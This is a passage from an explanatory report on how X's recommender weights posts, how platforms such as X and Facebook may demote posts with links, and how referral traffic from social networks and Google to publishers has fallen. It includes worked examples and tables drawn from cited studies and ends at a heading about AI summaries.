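Outsiders can also see more of how X's recommender works than they once could. According to NYU CSMaP, the 2023 release lacked key parameters, the trained models and the data. Researchers told Engadget that the January 2026 code wasn't much use for understanding how X works either. The May release included a small trained model that anyone could run. The August release added the weights in use, the rules for hiding posts, and the code that trains the full model, with synthetic data for trying that code.

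X still changes the weights every few weeks. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick reads the latest release with the help of the AI model Claude and reports that the weight for "not interested" has gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 now. Relative to a like, the penalty has shrunk from 86 times the weight to 79 times, because the weight for a like has risen from 0.5 to 0.708. Mick presents the penalty as growing, but only the proportions between weights affect the order.

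### A worked example

A simpler recommender, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the list of actions. It gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a long view 2. It has to order two posts, one that links to an article on another site and one that is a video.

| Action | Weight | Article: probability | Article: points | Video: probability | Video: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
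| Reply | 10 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Long view | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Score** | | | **0.16** | | **0.69** |
| Reading off the platform | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score with that added** | | | **0.91** | | **0.69** |

On the first three actions, the video scores more than four times as high as the article, mostly because of long views. People watch the video on the platform, but anyone interested in the article leaves to read it, so they spend hardly any time on the post. If the score includes a fourth term for reading off the platform, the article scores higher.

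The user, the posts and the original predictions were the same in both results. Leaving out one kind of response was enough to change the outcome. Nobody at this imaginary company had to decide that videos are better than articles, or even think about articles.

A company might leave it out for innocent reasons. It can measure how long someone watches a video on its own app to a fraction of a second, but it can see much less of what people do on someone else's website. It also earns nothing from the advertisements there.

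X's formula includes a term for clicking a link to another site, with a weight of 0.2. Going by the raw weights, a click predicted with certainty adds as much as 50 seconds of predicted viewing on X. Ten minutes of predicted viewing would add 2.4, twelve times as much as the click. JOPR warns against treating such sums as exchange rates, because the effect of a weight also depends on the range of the predictions it multiplies. Still, the formula counts each second spent on X, while the link term rewards only the click, however long the reader spends on the article.

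That may change. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, with uncertain effects on users' feeds. Better predictions of completed reading would help long posts on X, but they would help an article on another site only if X could tell that people had finished it. Outsiders have separately investigated whether platforms also hold back posts with links on purpose, by posting with and without links.

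### After the score

A feed sorted strictly by score would often be dull. It might show eight posts in a row from one prolific author, for example, so X adjusts the scores before choosing what to show.

The first post by any author keeps its full score. The software multiplies the second by 0.625, the third by 0.44 and the fourth by 0.34, and the multiplier never falls below 0.25. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. JOPR noticed that replies and reposts from accounts the user follows get the same 0.75, so only original posts from those accounts avoid this reduction. If a followed author's third post scores 0.90 and a stranger's only post scores 0.60, the adjustments lower them to 0.39 and 0.45, and the stranger's post appears first.

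Another step moves similar posts apart to add variety, which slightly lowers predicted engagement, meaning measured responses such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. To help newcomers, the August code could also lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen it.

The system then picks the 50 highest-scoring posts, checks them against the rules on spam, violence and other unwanted material, and shows 35, using the other 15 to replace any that fail. X applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. By JOPR's count, 26 of the checks apply only to these posts, so X may show a post to the author's followers but never recommend it to anyone else. The author still sees the post in its usual place, collecting likes from regular readers, but new readers stop finding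 it.

X adds advertisements last and avoids placing them next to posts that advertisers would object to. It can reorder the ranked posts to do this, so the final order doesn't depend only on what the user is likely to respond to.

### The feedback loop

The model learns from what people did with earlier posts, and an earlier version of the recommender chose most of those posts. Some of the system's mistakes are hard to correct because it trains mostly on responses to its own selections.

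Suppose a user would respond to 5% of posts about football and 5% of posts about cycling. With little early evidence, the model estimates 6% for football and 3% for cycling, and the feed has room for only one of them, so it shows football. The user responds to 5% of those posts, and the football estimate falls to 5%. The cycling estimate stays at 3% because the user never sees a cycling post. This process corrects overestimates but not underestimates. After a year, the user's record contains hundreds of responses to football and none to cycling, so it looks like the record of someone who only cares about football.

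Real systems are less rigid than this, since they also learn from similar users, some of whom do see posts about cycling. X's boost for newcomers also partly helps, because it produces responses to posts that the ranking would otherwise have buried. Mick reports that by the latest release, X was trying out new posts this way for authors with up to 50,000 followers, though only on people who read the language of the post. Experiments are needed to determine how much such loops narrow what people see in practice, because the formula alone can't show this.

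An expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) thinks the loop has political effects. In the expert's account, the model has learned from past likes, replies and reposts to show posts that attract a lot of attention. Populist and right-wing politicians get a disproportionate share of these responses through insults and emotional language, so Elon Musk, X's owner, can tilt the platform to the right without having anyone write a political preference into the code. This mechanism is plausible and would explain why reading the code for signs of bias could turn up nothing, but the code alone can't confirm it. To test it, someone would have to compare what the feed shows people with what they would have seen without ranking.

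Authors also adapt to the recommender. When X published its August weights, Social Media Today advised brands to aim for posts that people would share. By November, X had written labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to Mick, a post labeled as pushing for replies gets no credit for the replies the model predicts. Mick couldn't confirm that this was in force, because one of the switches controlling it isn't in the public code. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that publishing the code might help people game the recommender, as link spammers had gamed search engines.

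### Engagement and what people say they want

X's published list of predicted actions does not separate furious replies from friendly ones, and both get a weight of 5.

Under X's August weights, a provocative post can outrank a pleasant photograph that the user is eight times as likely to like. If the user has a 1% chance of liking the provocative post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of choosing "not interested", the post scores 0.005 + 0.100 − 0.043 = 0.062. A photograph with an 8% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.040 + 0.010 = 0.050. If the chance of "not interested" on the provocative post rose from 0.10% to 0.13%, the photograph would rank higher. The large negative weights are meant to demote such posts, but they depend on the model estimating very small probabilities accurately and on people pressing a button that they may rarely use.

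Researchers have to ask people whether ranking by engagement gives them what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in a preregistered study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets that the ranking selected with a chronological baseline, because a ranked feed full of anger might simply reflect how many angry tweets people post.

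The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked for them. This weakens the argument that people must want a ranked feed because they respond to it. It doesn't prove that people would be happier overall with a chronological feed, since the finding on preferences covers only political tweets and most people also use the platform for other things.

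Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with what users already believed. People may ask for less abuse and also for less disagreement, and a platform that followed only their stated preferences would give them both. They therefore recommend balancing the two measures rather than replacing one with the other.

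A transformer has since replaced the Twitter ranking system that was audited, but the problem seems to remain. In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* reported that a Stanford-led study had found that X's feed treats outrage as interest. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces the mismatch to conflicts within engagement itself. If that is right, a more accurate model won't fix it, because even a model that predicts angry replies perfectly will put the posts that provoke them near the top as long as the formula rewards replies of every kind.

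### Following a link and receiving a recommendation

The bicycle writer who linked to a retired mechanic's page was also making a recommendation. The table compares that link with a post about wheel repair in someone's For You feed.

| Step | Following the link | Receiving the post on X |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone or something chooses the item | The writer, while working on the page | Software, at the refresh or a few minutes before, using weights that X set |
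| 2. The choice draws on certain information | What the writer knows about wheels, the mechanic's page and the likely readers | The user's follows and past actions, and other people's responses |
| 3. The item reaches an audience | Every reader of the page gets the same link | This user gets it, and another user may not |
| 4. The user decides whether to look | From the link's words, the sentence around it and the address | From the post itself, which is already on the screen |
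| 5. The user wonders why it is there | The writer's text usually gives the reason | X's code gives the general method, but not the probabilities for this user and this post |
| 6. The user responds | The link stays as it was until the writer edits it | The response becomes material for later predictions |

The reasons for a link can be hidden too. The writer may be the mechanic's cousin, or may have taken money for the link, without disclosing it. But the reader knows who chose the link and can look at the writer's other links to judge their quality. A recommender has the advantage that it can show a post about wheels to someone who has never come across a bicycle site and whom no writer had in mind.

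X users can correct their feeds by muting accounts and words or choosing "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it gives users this control, though it would have preferred clearer controls. Finding out why a post appeared is harder. Someone who read all of X's code would know that a reply has a weight of 5, but not that the model gave them, say, a 2% chance of replying to a particular post, or which of their past actions led to that figure. In August, X began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited who saw their own posts over the past month. The tool doesn't explain why posts appear in their feeds.

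## Do platforms hold back posts that link elsewhere?

For years, people sharing an article on X left the link out of their post and put it in the first reply, because they believed X showed posts with links to fewer people. Users of Facebook and LinkedIn put links in the comments for the same reason.

Link demotion means that fewer people see a post because it contains a link to another site. A platform can cause this deliberately with an explicit rule. It can also cause it unintentionally if its ranking favors posts with more likes and replies, because people who leave to read an article often don't come back to like the post or reply. Comparisons of posts on X consistently find that those with links do worse, but most can't show which cause is responsible.

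### The walled garden as a business

A walled garden is a service whose owner wants users to meet their needs inside it and seldom leave for other sites. Companies that sell advertising have a financial reason to build one. If an app shows one advertisement a minute and earns a cent for each, a reader who leaves for a ten-minute article costs the company ten cents, unless the reader makes up the time in the app later.

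Facebook and X also sell links, and many of their advertisers pay only when somebody clicks through to a shop or other website. A business that gets those clicks from ordinary posts has less reason to buy them. But people like to share things they find elsewhere, so a platform that banned links would annoy its users. Most platforms allow links but make them less convenient.

Instagram doesn't make web addresses in captions clickable. Readers have to go to the poster's profile to find the link, which is why so many captions end with "link in bio".

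Most social apps also open links in an in-app browser instead of the phone's usual browser. Closing the page returns the reader to the same place in the feed. This is convenient, but the feed is always one tap away, and newspaper subscribers often have to log in again.

Readers often don't need to open the page, because the post shows a preview with a picture and headline. Some accounts replace the article with a summary. Daring Fireball's *Nieman Journalism Lab* (2026) quotes a post from an account called Leading Report, which condensed a Wall Street Journal story about Iran into one sentence. The post credited the newspaper but left out the link, so readers got the news without visiting the newspaper's site.

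Meta has also tried charging for links. From December 16, 2025, it limited some Facebook pages and professional profiles to two posts with links a month unless they subscribed to Meta Verified, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Facebook tests charging creators and businesses to post more than two links*. News publishers were reportedly exempt. Subscriptions cost between £9.99 and almost £400 a month, and the more expensive ones also let people put links in a few Reels. Meta said it wanted to find out whether letting subscribers post more links would make the subscription more valuable.

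Users in the test could still post unlimited links in comments and affiliate links, which pay the poster a commission on sales, without limit. Both take people off Facebook, so Meta probably cared more here about selling subscriptions than about keeping people on the site.

### Doctorow's argument

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, argues that platforms turn against the sites that supply them once those sites depend on the platforms. He calls this process "enshittification" and described it in a widely read January 2023 essay that used Facebook as one of its examples.

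In Doctorow's account, a platform first treats its users well. Once their friends have joined, users find it hard to leave because they would all have to leave together. The platform then uses its audience to attract businesses. Facebook showed publishers' links to people who hadn't asked for them, and publishers came to rely on the visits. It then reduced the reach of posts that had a short excerpt and a link, so publishers posted longer excerpts, until some were giving Facebook whole articles. In the last stage, the platform keeps as much of the value as it can and leaves users and businesses just enough to stay.

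Competition can also leave less room for links, which is one objection to Doctorow's argument that weak competition lets companies behave this way. Meta filled its feeds with strangers' videos because TikTok was taking its users, and those videos displaced links. The federal court that ruled for Meta in 2025 concluded that the company was giving people what they wanted. If so, links were displaced because people preferred the videos.

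This is a good objection to the claim that Meta exploited captive users, but it is weaker when applied to publishers. TikTok competed with Facebook for viewers but didn't offer newspapers a better place to post links, so its success gave Meta no reason to treat newspapers better.

### A rule or a side effect

Doctorow's argument explains why a company might want to demote links, but doesn't establish whether it does so on purpose. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, offered an innocent explanation in October 2025, writing that the in-app browser "covers the post and people forget to Like or Reply", so X can't tell whether the post is any good. Engadget's *X is testing a new way of opening links in posts* (2025) describes the fix X was trying, first on iPhones. When a reader opens a link, the post shrinks to the bottom of the screen, where its buttons stay within reach.

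The weights in X's August 2026 code show how large a side effect could be. Suppose a user has a 4% chance of liking a post without a link, a 0.5% chance of replying, and a predicted viewing time of six seconds. The post scores 0.020 + 0.025 + 0.024 = 0.069. Suppose adding a link halves the chances of a like and a reply, cuts predicted viewing time to four seconds, and gives the user a 10% chance of opening the link. The score becomes 0.010 + 0.0125 + 0.016 + 0.020 = 0.0585, which is 15% lower. Without the credit for opening the link, the score would be 44% lower.

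X may not always have given posts credit for clicks on outside links. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* (2026) found that the model in the January release predicted 19 kinds of response, but not these clicks. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the August weights, which do include them. X may have added them between January and August, or the January release may have been incomplete.

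An explicit rule and a side effect should leave different traces:

| What to look at | If X has a rule against links | If it is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The complete code and settings | A penalty that applies to links | No penalty, but lower predictions for posts with links |
| Links to competitors and to other sites | X can treat them differently | Similar losses, if readers behave similarly |
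| A browser that lets people like a post while reading | Views of posts with links stay low | Views recover as the model learns from the extra likes |
| Changes over time | Sudden, when X adds or drops the rule | Usually gradual, unless X changes the model or the app |

If a post with a link does badly from its first minute, that is only weak evidence that the platform deliberately penalizes links. A model trained on millions of earlier posts may predict few likes for anything with a link and rank it low before anyone has seen it.

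A third possibility is that people find many posts with links dull. Those posts would then get fewer likes even if X showed them to just as many people.

### The delayed links of 2023

The clearest evidence of deliberate interference comes from August 2023, when The Washington Post reported that X was adding a delay of about five seconds to links to sites Elon Musk had criticised, including The New York Times and Reuters. X removed some of the delays after the story appeared.

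In September, The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, tested for remaining delays. X replaces every address in a post with a short one on its own domain, t.co, which forwards the reader to the real page. The Markup timed this forwarding for 20 sites it thought X might target and for a control group picked at random from 1,924 domains. It requested the links every hour for four days from computers in New York, Detroit and Los Angeles.

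Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took 2,544 milliseconds on average, while links to the other 59 domains took 39. The delay was the same at all hours and in all three cities. The Markup found no such delay when it sent the same links through Bitly, another link shortener. A delay of two and a half seconds can lose readers. The Markup cites a 2017 Google study in which the probability of someone leaving a page rose by 32% when loading took three seconds instead of one.

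Readers then found more cases with a tool The Markup had published. The Markup's *Twitter Is Throttling Patreon Links, Creators Say It Undermines Their Livelihood* confirmed the same delay for WhatsApp, most links to Meta's Messenger, and Patreon, where fans pay artists monthly. Every new Patreon link The Markup created was slow, but dozens of older ones were not. The band Eve 6 earned close to $3,000 a month on Patreon, about five times its income from Spotify, and had already stopped posting its Patreon links on X.

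The Markup found that after a click, X delayed links to a handful of competing sites by the same length of time, but didn't delay links to most sites. Ranking can't produce that pattern, so somebody must have put those sites on a list. The tests show that X was willing to obstruct links to competitors in 2023, but not that it demoted links in general, because The Markup measured how fast X forwarded a click rather than how many people saw the post.

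### Comparing posts with and without links

The largest academic study of this question is *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2026). It uses two existing collections of posts, one about military aid to Ukraine from November 2022 to March 2023 and one about the 2024 US election. The researchers removed replies, reposts and quotes, which left 1.8 million posts in the Ukraine collection and 7.2 million in the election collection. They divided each post's views by its author's follower count so that accounts with many followers would not dominate the results.

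| Median views per follower | Ukraine, 2022–23 | US election, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| Link to a news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Link to another website | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| Link to another social platform | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| Link to something on Twitter or X | 0.097 | 0.029 |

In the Ukraine collection, posts without links got roughly seven times as many views per follower as posts with links to news or other websites. In the election collection, they got four to five times as many. The political leaning of the linked source made little difference, and for the most part its reliability didn't make much difference either.

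Galeazzi and colleagues say they can't establish a cause without access to the algorithm, but they think it's unlikely to be anything other than how the algorithm treats links. The last row of the table gives reason to doubt this. Posts that linked to something else on Twitter kept readers on the site, yet they also got only about 40% to 50% as many views per follower as posts without links. The Ukraine figure is based on just 1,463 posts, but the election figure is based on more than 24,000. Some of the gap between posts with and without links must therefore come from something other than readers leaving Twitter.

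The accounts themselves are a likely source of the difference in views per post. One account that Galeazzi and colleagues examined averaged 38 posts a day, 97.5% of them with links. An account like that would probably get few views per post even without links. Dividing views by follower count doesn't correct for how often accounts post or how interesting their posts are.

The same problem affects the comparison that Laura Hazard Owen published in Nieman Lab in April 2026. Owen used the AI model Claude to help collect the 200 most recent posts from each of 18 accounts, and added up the likes, comments and reposts. Fifteen accounts belonged to news organisations and three to aggregators that post breaking news without links. MediaCat's *Why Catturd beats the New York Times on X* gives some of the results:

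| Account | Followers | Posts with links | Median responses per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | over 50 million | 88% | 383 |
| Globe Eye News | under 1 million | 0% | 8,418 |

Per follower, Globe Eye News got more than a thousand times as many responses as The New York Times. Even the largest estimates of link demotion are far smaller than that, so most of the difference must have other causes. For example, many of the newspaper's followers may have stopped using X. Fox News, which included links in only 9% of its posts, did well, while the Daily Wire, which included them in 27%, got a modest response. The 18 accounts differ in too many ways to separate the effect of links from everything else.

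In a reply to the analyst Nate Silver, whose article had started the debate, Bier blamed The New York Times, saying it posted 100 links a day with one-sentence captions and gave people little reason to click. This explanation is self-serving, but it could be partly true.

Buffer, a company that sells tools for scheduling posts, has far more data. For *Do Posts with Links Affect Content Performance on X?* (Buffer, 2025), it analysed 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts. These are the typical engagement rates in August 2025:

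| Type of post | Accounts that don't pay X | Accounts that pay for Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.40% | 0.90% |
| Video | 0.25% | 0.85% |
| Image | 0.20% | 0.42% |
| Link | 0% | 0.28% |

Buffer concludes that X pushes posts with links down, but an engagement rate usually means responses divided by views. If X showed a post to half as many people and the same share responded, the rate wouldn't change. Low rates suggest instead that the people who saw these posts responded less, which would fit Bier's explanation or dull posts just as well. A median of zero means only that at least half of the posts with links got no response, which can easily happen on small accounts where a typical post gets one or two likes.

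For accounts that don't pay, the median for posts with links dropped to zero after March 2025 and stayed there. Readers don't all change their habits in one month, so X probably changed something. It could have been a rule against links from these accounts, or a change to the model or the app that unintentionally hurt them.

Posts with links also did worse before Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Hootsuite, which sells similar tools, compared 269 of its own tweets in a test that ended in January 2021. Only 12% had no link, but these made up 56% of its most successful tweets, even though the company had promoted some of the tweets with links through advertising and its employees. The test covered only one company and about 32 tweets without links, which its staff may have written with more care.

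### The same post with and without a link

To remove these differences, someone has to publish the same post with and without a link. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski did this in *How much does X suppress Substack links?*, after X had introduced its new browser. The post announced an experiment on link suppression and asked people to like it if they saw it. Kucharski published it with a link to Substack, a newsletter platform, and five minutes later without one. He posted a second pair twelve hours later in the opposite order, and a third pair twelve hours after that in the original order. Switching the order keeps the effect of going first from being mistaken for the effect of the link.

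The posts with links got 24% fewer likes on average. If links made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in fifty (p = 0.02). The posts with links also got 23% fewer views, but view counts varied so much that chance could easily explain this (p = 0.16). Kucharski had expected a larger effect.

This comparison is the best designed but by far the smallest, with six posts from one account. The post with the link came first in two of the three pairs, so the order wasn't fully balanced. Publishing the posts five minutes apart also put them in competition. In the 2026 code, X lowers the score of an author's second post in the same feed. If X already did this at the time of the test, a post that scored slightly lower because of its link would have lost more views for coming second, and the test would exaggerate the link's effect. A commenter pointed out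 that some followers get a notification for every post and see it however X ranks it, which would hide part of the effect.

These six posts included a request for a like, so readers were less likely to forget to give one. That makes Bier's explanation less convincing here, though the model could still have ranked the posts low because of what it had learned from other posts.

Kucharski's 23% is much lower than other estimates. The figures from Galeazzi and colleagues imply losses of about 75% to 87%, and PPC Land puts the loss at 94%. One small test can't rule out a larger effect on other accounts or at other times. But the estimated loss is much smaller when the author and the text stay the same, which suggests that differences between posts and accounts inflate the larger figures.

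### What Musk and Bier say

In 2024, Musk acknowledged that posts with links reached fewer people and described this as a by-product of an algorithm that rewards keeping people on X. On July 28, 2026, Bier told Mark Zuckerberg, who had posted about an article, that he did not need to put links in replies "anymore". The investor Paul Graham asked whether X had stopped penalising links, and Musk replied, "We haven't for over a year." X made no formal announcement, according to PPC Land (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed* that people who were still putting their links in replies were surprised.

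Musk's answer implies that X penalised links until some time before the end of July 2025. If so, both collections of posts that Galeazzi and colleagues analysed come from the period with the penalty and may partly reflect it. Kucharski's test, Owen's comparison and Buffer's August 2025 figures come from the period without it, yet in Buffer's figures, posts with links were still at zero for non-paying accounts.

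These later results don't prove that Musk was wrong, because a side effect could continue after X had removed a rule. Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the same thread. He recalled claims that X had never penalised links directly but had put indirect pressure on them, and said this pressure might still exist.

The published code partly supports Musk. PPC Land found no rule against links in the January 2026 release, but that release came more than five months after the supposed change, so it can't show whether there was a rule before. The latest release contains something close to one. According to Mick, X has built a 70% cut, currently switched off, for posts from strangers that get far more link clicks than usual or too many reposts for their number of likes. If X turned it on, the cut would apply to the links people most wanted to open, although X may intend it for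 clickbait.

Bier also said in April 2026 that people were clicking on links more than ever. Website owners can't easily check this against their own visitor numbers. After the browser change, traffic from X to Substack seemed to recover. Substack's chief executive first welcomed this, then explained that the new browser was loading pages before anyone had asked to see them, so some of the apparent visitors had never opened the page.

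### Facebook's figures

Meta regularly reports on what people in the United States see in Facebook's feed. In the first report, summarised in Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), posts with links made up just under 13% of views. Their share had fallen to 2.1% by the last quarter of 2024, according to figures in Social Media Today. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) gives 1.3% for the first quarter of 2026 and 1.1% for the second.

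Even 1.1% overstates how often people see a link to something they could read, because five of the eight most widely seen domains in the second quarter belonged to Giphy, a library of short animated pictures. But Meta counts links in posts, so it presumably misses links that people move to the comments. The figures also leave out advertisements, many of which link to other sites.

Part of the decline comes from unconnected content, which seldom includes links. The second-quarter figures allow a rough breakdown:

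| Source of the post | Share of all views | Share of these views with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 20.2% | about 1.5% |
| Groups the user joined | 14.6% | about 0.7% |
| Pages and public accounts the user follows | 14.8% | about 3.4% |
| Unconnected content | 36.6% | about 0.5% |
| Other | 13.8% | close to 0% |

Friends, groups and followed accounts together supply 49.6% of views. If 13% of those views still included a link, the share for the whole feed in 2021, links would appear in at least 6.4% of all views. The actual figure is 1.1%, so strangers' posts explain only about half of the decline. Links have also become much rarer in the posts people see from sources they chose.

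Facebook may be ranking posts with links lower, or people may be posting fewer links because few readers click on them any more. Each would encourage the other. Social Media Today says that Meta gave links lower priority when it moved away from news, which would make at least part of the decline deliberate. Meta could show how much of the decline comes from ranking by publishing the share of new posts that contain a link and the share of views those posts get. If 10% of posts from friends had links but got only 1.5% of views, ranking would be the likely cause, whereas equal shares of 1.5% would suggest that people are posting fewer links.

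### How to tell the explanations apart

Outsiders could repeat Kucharski's test on X with a few hundred accounts and three versions of the post instead of two. One would have no link, one would link to a page on X, and one would link to the same text on an outside site. Each account would publish one version a day in random order, so that the posts didn't compete. If both versions with links got fewer views than the one without, and by the same amount, the cause would be links in general and not readers leaving. If only the outside link reduced views, X would be favouring its own pages, either by a rule or because its model predicts fewer responses from people who leave.

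Researchers would need data from inside X to separate those two explanations. The browser that keeps the like button on screen reached iPhones first, so for a while X could compare iPhone users with everyone else. If Bier is right, iPhone users should have begun liking posts with links more often, and those posts should then have reached more people as the model learned from the new likes. If likes rose but views didn't, something else was holding the posts back.

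X's Under the Hood tool can only partly show whether X holds back posts with links. X expanded the tool in September 2026 to give users a better idea of possible restrictions on their posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*). If X put a restrictive label on posts because of their links, users might find it there. But the tool can't show a label for a post that ranks low only because the model expects it to get few likes, since that post has none.

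## How many people still reach outside websites?

Website owners can count the people who click on their links on a platform, even though they can't see how the platform ranks those links. A visit that begins with a click on another site or app is called a referral. Most public figures on referrals come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of news and media sites, so they describe publishers much better than shops, forums or personal pages.

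### Referrals from Facebook and X

Facebook sent publishers 43% fewer visitors in November 2025 than in May 2023, and X sent 46% fewer, according to Chartbeat data in Tobitt's *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (2026). Across 565 American and British news sites, referrals from Facebook halved between 2019 and 2025 and those from X fell by 75%, according to Goodwin's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*. Referrals from Reddit more than tripled, but it still sent fewer visitors than Facebook or X.

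Facebook's referrals rose by 9% in the year to November 2025, after it began showing more news, and X's rose by 15%. These gains started from a very low point. Working backwards, each network must have been sending only about half as many visitors in November 2024 as it had 18 months earlier.

X's referrals rose by 29% in the United States but fell by 22% in Europe. Musk has said that X had stopped penalising links by mid-2025. That could explain the American rise, but then something else, such as fewer Europeans using X, must have reduced referrals in Europe.

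Tobitt describes a Reuters Institute survey of 280 media leaders, most of whom planned to put less effort into both Facebook and X in 2026. Some of the future losses will therefore come from publishers posting fewer links.

### Referrals from Google

Google's referrals held up for longer, then fell quickly.

| Period | Traffic that Chartbeat measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | Google Search, worldwide | −33% |
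| November 2024 to November 2025 | Google Search, United States | −38% |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | Google Search, worldwide | −34% |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | Google Search, hundreds of publishers | −40% |
| Two years to early 2026 | Search engines, large publishers | −22% |
| Two years to early 2026 | Search engines, medium publishers | −47% |
| Two years to early 2026 | Search engines, small publishers | −60% |

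*Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the 40% fall was twice as steep as the previous year's. A 20% fall followed by a 40% fall leaves 48 of every 100 visitors.

The November figures partly reflect an unusual starting month. Referrals from Google Search in November 2025 were 33% lower than a year earlier but only 21% lower than in May 2023. They must therefore have been about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023, probably because Americans were looking up the results of the presidential election. The comparison between July 2025 and July 2026 avoids this problem and shows the steepest fall.

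Small publishers here have 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, and large ones have more than 100,000. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* gives the falls for each size group as changes over two years, while Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) labels the same figures as year-on-year. Small publishers lost the most either way, but we can't be sure how fast. Chartbeat thinks large sites are safer because readers know their names and go to them directly. Most personal websites get fewer than 1,000 views a day, so these figures don't cover them.

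### Why other figures look stable

Search, including Google Discover, supplied 15.5% of traffic to 565 American and British news sites in January 2019 and 19.0% in July 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. These figures were the basis for some 2025 headlines that Google's traffic to publishers was steady, but they don't separate Discover from search.

Discover is a feed of recommended articles in Google's mobile apps and on Android phones. People see it without entering a query, so a visit from Discover comes from a recommender system rather than a search.

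Goodwin reports that Google supplied 96% of these sites' search traffic and that Discover had become the largest source of traffic from Google, so ordinary Google searches brought in at most about 9% of the sites' traffic. The total looked stable because people who saw an article in a feed had replaced people who were searching for something. Discover has since stopped making up for the lost searchers, and its own referrals fell by 21% in the year to November 2025.

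A source's share of traffic can also stay level while the number of visitors it sends falls, if other sources shrink too. At these 565 sites, direct visits to home pages and landing pages had dropped from a pandemic peak of 16.3% of traffic to 11.5%, and social referrals had also fallen.

Chartbeat's weekly average of total page views fell by only 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, while page views from Google Search fell by a third. These figures are compatible because a site that gets 20% of its page views from search loses about 7% of its total when search views fall by a third. Most of the loss also came after the middle of 2025, so the full-year average reflects only part of it.

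Page views also include clicks from one page to another on the same site, so they don't measure how many people arrived. At news and media sites, these clicks rose from about 38% of page views in 2024 to 41% since November 2025. If we exclude them, and the pattern holds across the whole network, arrivals fell by between 6% and 10%. Chartbeat calls this redistribution and advises publishers to keep readers on their sites for longer, which its software helps them do.

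The latest figures are shares again. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026:

| Region | Search's share of page views, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 21% | 12% |
| Northern Europe | 19% | 13% |
| Asia Pacific | 24% | 17% |
| Latin America | 27% | 23% |
| Central Asia | 53% | 33% |
| Africa | 41% | 46% |

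Africa was the only one of ten regions where search gained share. Southern (2026) warns in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share alone doesn't prove that search sent fewer page views. But Chartbeat also says total traffic held steady. If that was true in North America, page views from search fell by 43% there, close to the 40% drop in the separate count of referrals.

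Traffic looks much worse in data from Similarweb, which estimates it from panels of users. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) uses this data to show that visits to top American news sites fell by 30% between November 2024 and August 2026. The comparison starts in the month of the presidential election and covers only the United States, so it probably exaggerates the general trend.

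### From a list of links to an answer

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are summaries written by an AI model, above the ordinary results for many American searches. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google says it writes a summary when the summary would add something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality, but it doesn't publish the criteria it uses to decide this.

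The software then finds relevant pages using Google's ordinary ranking systems. A version of Gemini, Google's AI model, receives the question and text from those pages, then writes a few sentences combining information from them. The software adds links to some of the pages. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

AI Mode is a separate part of Google Search that works more like a chatbot. It splits a question into several searches, writes one longer answer from the results, and lets the user ask follow-up questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can also search the web, but they can instead answer from what the model learned in training. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that, in its tests, 82% of responses from the chatbot Grok and 38% of those from Gemini cited no website.

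In an AI-generated answer, the link remains only as a citation. The retired mechanic's page may have supplied the whole method for straightening the wheel, but readers get the method before they see the link. They also don't get the bicycle writer's opinion that the mechanic explains it well. In April 2025, AI Overviews on desktop highlighted at most three sources unless the user clicked to see more.

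For years, site owners who blocked Google's software to keep their pages out of AI answers would also have disappeared from its search results, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Regulators have begun to address this problem.

### How much summaries reduce clicks

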